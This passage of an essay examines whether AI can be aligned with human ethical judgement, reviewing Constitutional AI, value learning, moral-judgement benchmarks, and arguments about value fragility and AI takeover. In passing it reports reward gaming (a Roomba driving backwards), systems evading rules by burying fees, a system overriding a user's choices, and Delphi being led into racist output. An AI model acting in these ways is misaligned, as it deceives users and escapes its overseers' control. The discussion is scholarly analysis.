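Human feedback is slow and expensive, so developers now get much of their feedback from AI models. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI. Its researchers wrote a short list of principles, such as choosing the less harmful answer. A model used these principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten versions. A model then compared pairs of answers by the same principles, and the researchers trained a reward model on its choices. They still used human choices to teach the model to be helpful.

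The written principles leave most of the judgement to the model that applies them, so they are not a full specification. "Choose the less harmful answer" does not settle whether telling the woman to go is more harmful than telling her to stay. The model has to judge that, using what it learned from human writing and earlier training. Human judgement therefore still enters the process, although less directly than when a person compares the answers. If the judging model misses the signs that the father is controlling, the model it trains may learn to miss them too.

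The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 is much longer. It gives reasons for its instructions and generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules. It says that rules are more predictable and transparent, make violations easier to spot, and make a model harder to manipulate. But it also says, much as Aristotle said about laws, that rules often fail to anticipate situations and can lead to bad results when followed rigidly where they don't serve their purpose.

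The constitution gives a further reason for limiting strict rules, which applies only to systems that learn. A model trained to recommend professional help whenever someone raises an emotional topic, even when this is not in the person's interest, might learn that it is the kind of system that cares more about protecting itself than about the person. Anthropic therefore keeps only a few absolute rules, such as never helping anyone to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Aristotle, too, allowed rules without exceptions against murder and theft.

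The constitution also says that it uses words such as "good" and "wise" in their ordinary sense, without defining them. The essay in VoegelinView argues that goodness cannot be programmed because it has no definition, but Anthropic expects a model to learn how people use such words without a definition, as children do. The constitution is not evidence that this will work, because Claude may not follow it.

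Claims about alignment can influence decisions before anyone has checked them. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because Anthropic claimed that Constitutional AI was aligned with human values. They say nobody had independently evaluated this claim.

Lambert describes three main parts of the training that models now receive after learning to predict text. They are training on example answers, training on feedback about preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when a program confirms that its answer is correct. The third method suits mathematics and computer code, but no program can check whether the woman should move. Training for questions like hers still depends on a person or a model judging the answer.

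### Learning values instead of preferences

A choice between two answers gives little information about why someone made it, so some researchers want to collect the reasons as well. In 2024, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute tested a method for doing this with 500 Americans. Lowe had previously been one of the leaders of the InstructGPT team.

A chatbot asked each participant how an AI system should respond to a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It kept asking what they would pay attention to there, and then summarised their answers on a "values card". Participants also judged pairs of values, deciding whether a person who moved from one to the other would have become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a network they call a moral graph, which shows the values people consider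 wiser in each situation. About 89% of participants felt that the process had represented them well.

A card for the woman's question might be about noticing whether a parent's request leaves an adult child free to refuse. Such a card is closer to practical wisdom than a preference for answer B over answer A, because it describes what to look for in a situation. It might help a model recognise a controlling father in a case unlike any that people had rated. But the participants' approval of the process doesn't prove that the resulting advice would be good.

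Edelman, Lowe, Klingefjord, Tan Zhi-Xuan and others developed the idea further in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025). They argue that AI systems and institutions should both be aligned with what people value. In their view, it is not enough for AI systems to do what their operators want, because a company may be pursuing something that is bad for people, such as keeping them on an app for as long as possible. To align both, they propose "thick models of value", which would represent values in enough detail to distinguish them from passing preferences. They think utility functions leave out too much and plain written principles are too vague.

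These proposals respond to real weaknesses in learning from preferences, and they give weight to the idea that good judgement depends on noticing the right things. They all still rely on computation, with AI systems expected to learn and apply the richer values.

### Many values can explain the same behaviour

Another objection to value learning is that behaviour does not reveal what people value. A woman who stays in her job may love the work, or she may hate it but be afraid of change. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even complete knowledge of her behaviour would not be enough to tell which.

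"Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) divides the explanation of a person's behaviour into two parts: a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which represents how she turns what she wants into action, including her biases and mistakes. Every possible reward function fits her behaviour, because we can always pair it with a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the actions she takes.

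Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and they find that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
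| --- | --- |
| Nothing | She does what she does, whatever she wants |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | She always picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does at each moment | She always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |

All three are simple for the same reason. Any explanation that fits her behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it, so it can't be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. Each absurd explanation consists of that description plus a few lines of code. A realistic explanation needs more, because it must distinguish her mistakes from her real aims. For example, experiments have found that irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would need many details like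 this.

A fourth problem is that we can reverse both parts of the sensible explanation and still predict exactly the same behaviour. If the sensible explanation is that she loves her work and is fairly good at getting what she wants, the reversed one is that she hates her work and is fairly good at getting the opposite of what she wants. The reversed explanation is almost as simple, since it only adds two minus signs.

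A machine built to help the woman needs the right explanation, because on one explanation it should help her keep her job, and on the other it should help her lose it. In physics, the choice would hardly matter. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the theorem, points out that if two theories make the same predictions about everything, we can use either.

Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that a realistic explanation is more complex is a conjecture, which they support with informal arguments. Their results also depend on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation was the shortest program. They assume that no reasonable language would be like that.

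Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people constantly work out what other people want and which of their actions are mistakes, and they often agree. The theorem applies to people as well as machines, so people must be relying on shared assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a machine given a few of them could infer the rest. This is close to McDowell's explanation of why we expect the pupil to write 1002 after 1000.

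They use a game of poker to illustrate what further evidence might look like. Alice has a strong hand, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. She calls his bet. She may want to win the money and have worked out that he probably does not have the tens. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and have inferred from his confidence that he has them. If we could read the program in her head, we could see whether she was estimating the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But even then, we would have to assume that the parts of the program mean what they seem to mean.

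Feedback methods already contain a normative assumption. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that raters choose the better answer more often than the worse one, which rules out the possibility that they systematically choose what they hate. But it treats all errors as random, so if raters are regularly impressed by a confident tone, the reward model will learn to score confident advice higher.

The theorem is less of a problem for a system that only has to predict which advice a wise person would choose. Such a system does not need to separate the person's values from their mistakes, because every explanation that fits the person's behaviour makes the same prediction. The problem arises if we want the system to give better advice than its raters, because it would have to identify which of their choices were wrong. The theorem does not support P2 in either case, since each of the competing explanations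 could be computable.

Armstrong and Mindermann also worry about systems that act on what they learn. Suppose a system is built to satisfy the woman's preferences as fully as possible, and its model of her includes her frequent mistakes. It might satisfy more of her preferences by taking her decisions away from her or by changing what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their mathematics does not yet include self-determination.

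According to Smart and colleagues, the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that any finite set of observations of a language model fits infinitely many misaligned functions, so the model is always far more likely to be misaligned than aligned. The first claim is true, as it was for Wittgenstein's pupil. But most pupils still learn to count in twos, so the number of wrong possibilities does not determine how likely they are. Training may favour some functions over others, and Arvan needs a reason to think it favours the misaligned ones.

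### What alignment researchers mean by values

Researchers who train systems to follow human values seldom say what they think values are. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on the subject and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. Most of the papers (82%) used preferences to represent values, while 9% based values on principles. The methods in 87% involved maximising utility, and 91% named no specific group of people whose values the system should follow. Only 29 papers reported how many people had rated answers.

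These results partly reflect how Smart and colleagues chose the papers. They started with four influential works, including Christiano et al. and Ouyang et al., and searched for papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. Papers that cite the main works on learning from preferences are likely to use preferences. The sample also predates the 2026 constitution and *Full-Stack Alignment*.

Some of the findings are also more reliable than others. The researchers who read the papers agreed about 84% of the time on whether a paper used utility maximisation and 75% of the time on whether it defined values, but only 51% of the time on whether it treated values as fixed or changing. Their finding that 53% of papers treated values as fixed is therefore not very reliable. They report overall agreement of around 85%, although their figures for fifteen separate questions average about 70%.

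An independent review supports the main finding. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, analysed 172 papers and found that definitions of value alignment varied and were often shallow, and that some papers gave none. They propose defining it as a continuing process in which people and machines work out what abstract values require in different situations and balance the conflicting demands of different groups.

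Smart and colleagues argue that alignment research has adopted an economic picture of people as individuals who maximise utility, and has ignored what anthropologists know about how values depend on culture. They also worry about studies that replace human raters with AI models, which they call "alignment without humans". These are good reasons to doubt that a high score from a reward model means a system serves human values.

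They are weaker reasons to think the systems must judge badly, because a system might learn to give good advice from people who have no theory of value, as networks learned to recognise faces. But it is easy to check whether a network has recognised the right face. When a model's advice to the woman differs from a rater's, a developer who has never said what good advice is meant to achieve will find it hard to decide which is wrong.

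## How closely trained models match human ethical judgement

P2, read as a claim about performance, means that no algorithm judges well even in most cases, and experiments can count against that. Since 2021, researchers have compared the moral verdicts and advice of language models with those of crowdworkers, philosophers and a newspaper columnist. Developers have since replaced most of the models tested, so the scores are better evidence of what some algorithms could already do than of how well the latest ones judge.

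### Delphi and the verdicts of crowdworkers

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put online Delphi, a program that gave a moral verdict on any action a visitor typed in. Its developers had trained it on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the original paper on Delphi, the judgements came from existing datasets that crowdworkers had labelled. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, add that the crowdworkers were mostly educated, white Americans.

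Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on people's judgements about particular cases rather than on a list of moral principles. They trace this approach to the American philosopher John Rawls, who suggested in 1951 that collecting such judgements from many people would reveal the patterns behind them.

On 1,000 unseen examples from the same collection, Delphi's verdicts matched those of crowdworkers 92.8% of the time. GPT-4's matched 79.5% of the time, but its prompt contained no example answers. That may explain part of the gap, since the older GPT-3 improved from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included them.

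Delphi could also adjust its verdict to the context. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. Its developers wrote 259 situations that added details like these to simple actions. The details always moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5% of cases by the same amount. An algorithm that had learned only from examples therefore showed a modest version of the holistic judgement in P1.

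Visitors soon found much worse answers. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that people could easily get Delphi to make racist, sexist or pro-genocidal statements, and that the website added a disclaimer within days. Small changes in wording could also change the verdict. In an example from Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?*, becoming a robot was "bad" but becoming a cyborg was "acceptable".

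Jiang and colleagues measured some of these failures by combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of all the statements, and with about 6% of those that concerned people of different economic status, such as the poor and the homeless. When the statements said that people *should* have these rights, it disagreed with only 0.2%. Part of this difference may be reasonable, because the first wording can be read as a description of the world, where poor people often lack rights they ought to have.

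The developers reduced the 1.3% error to 0.7% by training Delphi on people's corrections of its answers to questions from the public website. They also combined Delphi with ten explicit moral principles, which made it 3.7 percentage points more accurate on questions that visitors had designed to make it fail, but about 2 points less accurate on ordinary ones. Jiang and colleagues conclude that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions.

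Even a perfect score would have shown only that Delphi could predict what a certain group of people would say. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the original paper, accuses the developers of confusing descriptive ethics, the study of what people think is right, with normative ethics, the study of what is right. The developers had described Delphi as descriptive, but someone who asks a program whether they may do something and gets the answer "it's wrong" will naturally take this as a verdict.

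Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, make a similar point using arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as saying that division always makes numbers smaller. In the same way, if most crowdworkers shared a prejudice, Delphi would score lower if its answers contradicted that prejudice.

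### GPT-4o and the Ethicist

Later experiments asked people to rate a model's advice instead of testing whether it matched human verdicts. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, with advice from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

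This result is striking because Appiah is an expert and his readers' problems are often much like that of the woman with the ailing father. But the raters judged how the advice read, not what happened to anyone who followed it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that we should be skeptical of such studies, given how difficult the Ethicist's questions are.

Raters may also have been responding to good prose. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* replies to a similar experiment, in which people compared ten pairs of answers to moral questions, with one answer in each pair from a university student and the other from ChatGPT-4. It attributes the model's apparent superiority to style. If style also influenced the ratings of Appiah and GPT-4o, the study by Dillion and colleagues is stronger evidence that people liked the model's advice than that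 the advice was wise.

### Biases that a single answer does not reveal

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) looked for errors that would be hard to notice in a single piece of advice. They gave 22 realistic dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. An early version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3.

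The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set a person's own interests against the common good. In dilemmas that set the benefits of an action against a moral rule, the models showed a stronger omission bias than the people did, which is a preference for doing nothing over acting.

Cheung and colleagues found the omission bias again in a second study with 490 people. They also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", even when the question was reworded so that "no" meant the opposite action. People did not have this tendency. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases persisted in more naturalistic dilemmas, where people showed neither.

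Suppose the woman asks a model with a strong bias towards answering "no" whether she should leave her job. It advises her to stay and gives sensible reasons. If she had asked whether she should keep her job, it might have advised her to leave, with equally sensible reasons. She would see only one of these answers, and so would a rater in an experiment like Dillion and colleagues'. Advice can therefore earn high ratings even when the wording of the question determined what it was.

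These biases are a serious defect in an adviser, but they give little support to P2. GPT-4o did not show the bias towards "no", so an algorithm can avoid it. Developers can also measure a bias in a consistent direction and train the model against it.

### The ceiling that disagreement sets

When raters disagree, no model can match all of them. If 70% of raters think the woman should stay and 30% think she should go, a model that outputs "stay" will match a randomly chosen rater 70% of the time, and no other answer would do better.

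A model can usually match individual raters more often than they match each other. The contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If 84% of them took one side on every question and 16% took the other, two contractors chosen at random would agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73), but a model that always took the majority's side would match a contractor 84% of the time. The actual maximum match rate depends on how opinion divides on each question. So a model that predicts raters as well as they predict each other may still have room to improve, and one that predicts them better doesn't necessarily have better judgement than they do.

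Such a ceiling also makes scores hard to compare. Delphi's score of 92.8% partly reflects how many of its test questions were uncontroversial, such as whether it is good to help a friend. A model could score far lower on a set of real dilemmas and still judge better than Delphi.

Disagreement may also mean that there is no single correct answer. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the ethical abilities of language models. Of these, 52 scored the models against a "ground truth", usually the judgements of crowdworkers or experts, while only 10 examined whether a verdict was within the range reasonable people might accept. If Chang is right that some options are on a par, raters who split evenly over the woman's choice might all be judging well, and a benchmark that marked half of them wrong would be flawed.

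However, disagreement does not excuse every difference between models. *Language Model Moral Competence*, MINT Lab's review of the field, describes a test on more than 10,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Llama 2 blamed the post's author in 79.2% of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared the author in 86.9%. The two models therefore gave opposite verdicts in at least 66% of cases, too many for both to have judged the posts well. When the researchers combined the verdicts of several models, the combined verdict was close to the human consensus.

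### Marking the reasons instead of the verdict

Researchers can assess how well a model reasons about a dilemma even when more than one answer is defensible. *MoReBench* (2025) does this for 1,000 dilemmas, which range from whether to eat a friend's unappealing cooking to whether an AI agent should bend reporting rules to get medicine to sick children. Its developers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, about two thirds of whom had doctorates. For each dilemma, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, such as mentioning a particular person the decision would affect, and gave each a weight from −3 to +3. Another expert then reviewed the list.

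The developers tested 14 models on half of the dilemmas. They graded the models' thinking traces, the text a reasoning model writes before its answer, by having another language model check each criterion.

| Model | Avoids harmful advice | Weighs considerations against each other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 84.6% | 51.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 82.5% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.7% | 26.9% |
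| Qwen3-235B | 83.9% | 65.1% |
| Average of all 14 models | 81.1% | 47.9% |

Each percentage is the share of criteria that a model's reasoning satisfied. The paper's text gives somewhat lower averages, but its results for individual models support the figures in the table.

The models did worst at explaining how different considerations bear on each other, as defenders of P2 would expect. Their moral reasoning scores barely correlated with their scores in mathematics and programming, so rapid progress in those subjects may not improve moral reasoning. When the developers asked models to reason according to a particular moral theory, the models met 65.9% of the criteria for Kant's ethics and 58.0% for Aristotle's, with results for the latter ranging from 27.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 74.7% for Qwen3-235B.

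The low scores need to be interpreted cautiously. For commercial models such as GPT-5, the benchmark's developers usually had only a summary of the thinking trace, which may omit considerations that the model took into account. Longer traces also tend to meet more criteria, which may be why some small models beat larger ones from the same company. Moral philosophers wrote high-quality arguments about 30 of the dilemmas, and these scored only 0.53 on average, where 1 is perfect. This score uses the criteria's weights, so it is not directly comparable with the percentages, but it suggests that a good human reasoner would not get close to full marks either.

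A second group of philosophers argued for the opposite conclusions and scored 0.55 on the benchmark, almost the same as the first group. So the benchmark's criteria seem to reward good reasons whichever side they support.

Most of these tests concern right and wrong, which is only part of whether a life goes well. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* covers more, with 1,229 questions across seven dimensions of flourishing, including character, meaning and finances. The questions come from sources such as academic papers and professional licensing exams. Some have a fixed correct answer. Language models instructed to act as experts in each dimension grade the answers to the rest.

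An answer about money can also gain or lose marks for its effect on character or meaning. This suits the woman's question, since advice that protected her pension but ignored her relationship with her father would be poor. But the judges are language models, so they may overlook the same things as the model they judge. And because the benchmark measures the quality of answers, a model could score well without improving anyone's life.

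### Finding what matters in a situation

Aristotle thought that practical wisdom includes seeing which features of a situation matter. Written test cases usually point out those features to the model. Kilov and colleagues describe how case writers leave out irrelevant details, use loaded words such as "steal" and "lie", and end with a question that makes it obvious there is a dilemma. Readers then assume that anything mentioned is there for a reason.

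The woman's own account might include the price of train tickets, a dispute about the garden fence and her father's habit of falling ill whenever she books a holiday. A test case might begin, "A woman's controlling father asks her to move home." The word "controlling" gives the model the judgement that a wise friend would have had to make. Of the 69 papers in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, only one gave models raw information and left them to find the morally relevant details, and only three tested whether models could tell that they needed to know more.

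Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to find out how much this matters. They gave the same cases to six models and to members of the public, and asked each to identify the important features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. In each experiment, nearly 600 non-experts then compared pairs of answers.

One experiment used 12 cases from published research. The other used 12 unpublished cases, which the researchers had edited to remove morally loaded language and which mixed the important features with irrelevant ones. The table shows how often a rater would prefer the model's answer about which features mattered to the human one, as calculated from the results with the Bradley-Terry formula.

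| Model | Published cases | New cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |

On the published cases, no model did significantly worse than the human answers in any of the five tasks, but on the new cases, three of the six models did worse at identifying what mattered. Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard tests may greatly overestimate models' moral reasoning. However, the published cases may have been in the models' training data, so some of the decline could be because the new cases were unfamiliar rather than because their important features were harder to find.

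The human answers also set a fairly high standard, because the researchers chose the best of several answers for each case. Three models still did about as well as those answers on the new cases. This is evidence against the idea that no algorithm can pick out what matters from a description that does not highlight it.

The raters are another weak point. Professional philosophers also answered the new cases, and raters did not prefer the philosophers' answers to the public's. Perhaps ordinary people reason about everyday dilemmas as well as philosophers do, or perhaps the raters could not recognise better reasoning. On average, about 73% of raters agreed with the majority about which answer was better, but this figure would be about 64% even if eight people chose by tossing coins.

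Even the new cases were short written descriptions. A friend who visited the father might notice that he walks perfectly well when he thinks nobody is looking. A model given only the woman's account cannot notice this, although it could ask her whether she has ever seen anything like it.

### The same dilemma in different words

A good adviser should also give the same advice when someone describes the same situation in different words. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested this on nine frontier models. They put the models in the role of an AI agent that had to act, rather than asking them for advice.

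In one scenario, the agent monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests it needs to act immediately. In another, it must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who has said she cannot afford it. In the third, it must decide whether to directly answer a customer's question about data or only link to the privacy policy.

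Libert and colleagues did not treat either choice as correct in these dilemmas. They looked for four properties that they think any coherent way of deciding must have:

- Rewording a scenario without changing anything relevant should not change the decision.
- As one thing gets steadily worse, such as the size of the leak, the decision may change at some point but should not switch back and forth.
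- The agent should not act about half the time and wait the other half when the situation is exactly the same.
- If everyone affected prefers one option and the people in charge permit it, the agent should choose it.

They wrote five versions of each scenario at each of five severity levels and ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. They also ran variants in which one option was clearly better. This came to 10,500 trials per model.

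No model was coherent in all three scenarios, and success in one did not predict success in another. In the most extreme case, rewording a scenario caused a 99-percentage-point change in how often a model took the action. Chance cannot explain a difference this large. If a model acted half the time, its rate in 100 trials would typically vary by only about 5 points.

These dilemmas are hard and have two defensible answers, but that does not excuse the model's inconsistency. A person torn between the options might act in some trials and wait in others, but we would expect a similar mixture for each wording. This model's choices almost reversed between one wording and another. A benchmark that used only one of the wordings would have recorded the same answer in nearly every trial and missed the problem.

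MINT Lab reports a milder version of this problem in an earlier study of 20 models and 1,730 dilemmas. Even the best models gave the same answer to different wordings of the same dilemma only 60–80% of the time.

Libert and colleagues conclude that agents based on language models are not yet the kind of thing that can be aligned. This goes too far, because the 99-point change is the largest they found and three scenarios are a small sample of what agents do. They also did not test people, who can be inconsistent too. A system that was consistent in ordinary situations but erratic in hard ones would still be partly aligned, though it would be unsuited to decisions such as how to respond to a chemical leak.

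Consistency is also not enough for good judgement. An agent that always waited would fully satisfy the first three properties and fail only when acting was clearly better.

### Good answers and moral competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a 2026 *Nature* paper by Haas and colleagues, distinguishes moral performance, which is giving morally acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them in response to the relevant moral considerations. Haas and colleagues warn that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which they call the "facsimile problem".

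This difference affects how much we can infer from a good score. If a model has learned that advice about ailing parents usually recommends compassion and a frank conversation, it may do well on most such questions but fail the woman whose father is controlling her. A competent model would be more likely to notice how her case differs. UAB, the American university where one of the roadmap's co-authors works, quotes the paper as saying that proof of competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

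Researchers can test for the effects of competence in this sense by changing a detail that matters and keeping everything else the same, or by changing the wording and keeping every relevant detail. Libert and colleagues' results suggest that current agents often fail the second kind of test.

Some people use "moral competence" in a stronger sense, which requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that current language models lack competence in this sense, and these experiments do not test for it.

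As a claim about performance, P2 is hard to defend in its general form. Several algorithms have answered short written dilemmas in ways that people rated as highly as other people's answers, and sometimes slightly higher, even though nobody had codified the judgements involved. Critics who said that no program could respond sensibly to a conflict between honesty and kindness were wrong about conflicts that can be described in a paragraph.

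A believer in P2 can retreat to the narrower claim that algorithms will not judge well when a situation is unfamiliar, important details are buried among trivial ones, and nobody has described the situation to the algorithm in suitable words. The results for the new cases and the reworded scenarios give this claim some support. The claim still matters, because people make many of the decisions that shape their lives in such situations. But it is also a prediction about future systems, and some models already match people on the new cases, which counts against it.

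Better tests could settle more of the dispute. Researchers could give a model several months of the woman's messages to her friend, instead of a summary, and see whether it noticed the pattern in her father's requests. They could also ask people a few years later how the advice had turned out, although no one would know how the alternative would have gone. Anyone who defends P2 as a claim about performance should be able to say in advance which results would prove it wrong.

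## Whether alignment needs exact agreement with human judgement

P4 is the premise that a system is aligned to the good life only if it can produce the judgements in question. The argument threatens AI alignment in general only under two doubtful assumptions: that alignment means alignment to the good life, and that a system that sometimes judges wrongly is not aligned.

### Six targets for alignment

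In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things that developers might align an AI system with. Suppose the woman with the ailing father tells a system to write and send her resignation letter.

| Target | What the system tries to do | What it might do with the letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | What she literally tells it to do | Send it at once |
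| Expressed intentions | What she means | Send it after Friday, because she is waiting for a bonus |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | Hold it back, because she has written three such letters and sent none |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Send it only if she would still want to go after learning what she would lose from her pension |
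| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Send it only if leaving would make her life go better |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as a person or society defines this | Also consider what she owes her father and her colleagues |

Only the fifth target directly requires judging what makes her life go well, although the sixth may include such a judgement. Following her informed preferences requires predicting what she would want if she knew all the facts, and that could still be bad for her.

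Literal obedience is a poor target for alignment. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values* describes a programmer who wanted his Roomba to stop bumping into furniture. He rewarded it for speed and penalised it whenever its front bumper hit something, so it learned to drive backwards. A system that correctly inferred his intention would have avoided this without needing a theory of how he should live.

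However, following someone's intentions can still require an idea of the good life. If the woman tells the system to do whatever is best for her, it needs some idea of what that is. Gabriel also points out that people sometimes intend to harm themselves or others, and that their preferences adapt to their circumstances. For example, a woman who has given in to her father for thirty years may have stopped wanting anything else.

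Gabriel therefore favours principles that combine several targets, such as one that lets people direct a system as they like unless this would harm someone else. He thinks designers need fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept, but do not have to find the true moral theory first. In practice, an AI system would have to align with beliefs about value rather than with value itself.

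Gabriel separates a minimalist idea of alignment, which ties AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from a maximalist one, which requires the correct or best scheme. P4 fits the maximalist idea. Gabriel thinks we may eventually need to go beyond minimalism, since a safe and reliable system could still be far from what is best. That is a reason to want a better system, but it does not make the safe one misaligned.

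### What a cautious system has to compute

A minimalist system might help with ordinary requests, refuse to cause serious harm and leave hard questions to the person who asked. A program that refused every request would be easy to write and would avoid most harm, but nobody would use it. A useful system has to recognise which requests are dangerous and which questions it is likely to get wrong.

Suppose a bad answer is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary "I can't settle this for you". If the chance of a bad answer is *p*, the expected harm from answering is 20*p* and the harm from deferring is 1, so the system should defer whenever *p* is above 5%. This rule requires a reasonable estimate of how likely the system is to be wrong, but it does not require the right answer.

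The figure of 20 is itself a value judgement, but a rough estimate is enough. If the right figure were 15, the threshold would be 6.7%, and most decisions would be the same. A more serious problem is that a system may be confident and wrong. Deferring can also do harm when someone needs help immediately.

Deciding what counts as harm takes some judgement about what is good for people. But people who disagree about whether the woman should leave her job can agree that a system should not help her brother forge their father's signature.

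The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends a similar target in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic. He argues that a system that safely follows instructions can have more flaws than one we would trust to run the world unsupervised. An image classifier can be reliable enough to use even if it makes mistakes no person would make. Similarly, a system's motives could be rather unlike ours, provided it behaves safely in the dangerous situations it actually meets.

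For this purpose, Carlsmith wants systems to have motives that concern actions more than outcomes. A system with a rule against lying would refuse to lie now even if it predicted that refusing would lead it to tell five lies later, whereas a system that tried to minimise its total number of lies would lie now.

But many companies will also want systems that pursue long-term results, and such a system may look for ways around its rules. If a care company tells it to increase profits without lying, it might bury the fees on page 40 of the contract. If the company forbids that, the system might just turn to the next-best trick. Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien motives to refuse opportunities for power, although he is more optimistic than some that it could work.

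### Near misses under strong optimisation

A cautious system can safely be wrong about some things because it does not try to remake the world. The American AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky is concerned with systems that would. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues that a future shaped by goals not inherited in detail from human values would contain almost nothing worthwhile, even if those goals included most of what we care about.

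Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost every human value except a dislike of boredom. It finds the best experience and repeats it forever. Another mind wants the feeling of helping a friend or making a discovery, but doesn't care whether it has really done so. A third makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them. He claims that there is more than one value whose omission would be this destructive, but he doesn't claim that this is true of every value.

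If he is right, a good approximation of human values might be nearly worthless when a powerful system acts on it, and P4 would have to require near-perfect agreement. *An even deeper atheism* (Carlsmith 2024) discusses a possible explanation called "extremal Goodhart". The name comes from Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people make it a target. Slightly wrong values may rank familiar options much as the right ones do. A more powerful search covers a much larger range of options, where the two rankings may no longer agree. For example, smiling faces are usually a sign of happy people, but not in a world filled with lifelike dummies.

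Carlsmith observes that this argument also applies to differences between people. He has friends who would be content with life in an experience machine, though Yudkowsky thinks that would destroy almost all value. If small differences are fatal, each of us should fear what any other person would do with unlimited power. We should even fear our own future selves, because reading a book might change our values slightly.

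People with different values live together, partly because none of them has unlimited power. The danger in Yudkowsky's examples therefore depends on how hard and how freely a system pursues its goals, as well as on how accurate those goals are. Carlsmith's *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024) defines value fragility as a claim about what happens under "extreme optimization". If P4 required values that would be safe under those conditions, probably no human would meet it.

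This reply is only partly reassuring, because AI could upset the balance of power that protects people from one another. Carlsmith warns that several powerful systems, all indifferent to us, might be no better than one. In his later essay, he accepts for the sake of argument that a system that pursued imperfect long-term goals hard enough would create a nearly worthless world, and he concludes that developers should avoid building such systems.

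Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion mathematically in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They assume that human preferences are too complex to codify, and give conditions under which a sufficiently capable system with a fixed goal, defined by outcomes, will produce a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe while still producing valuable results. So an imperfect system could still be useful even if values can't be codified.

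### Choosing the best of 1,000 plans

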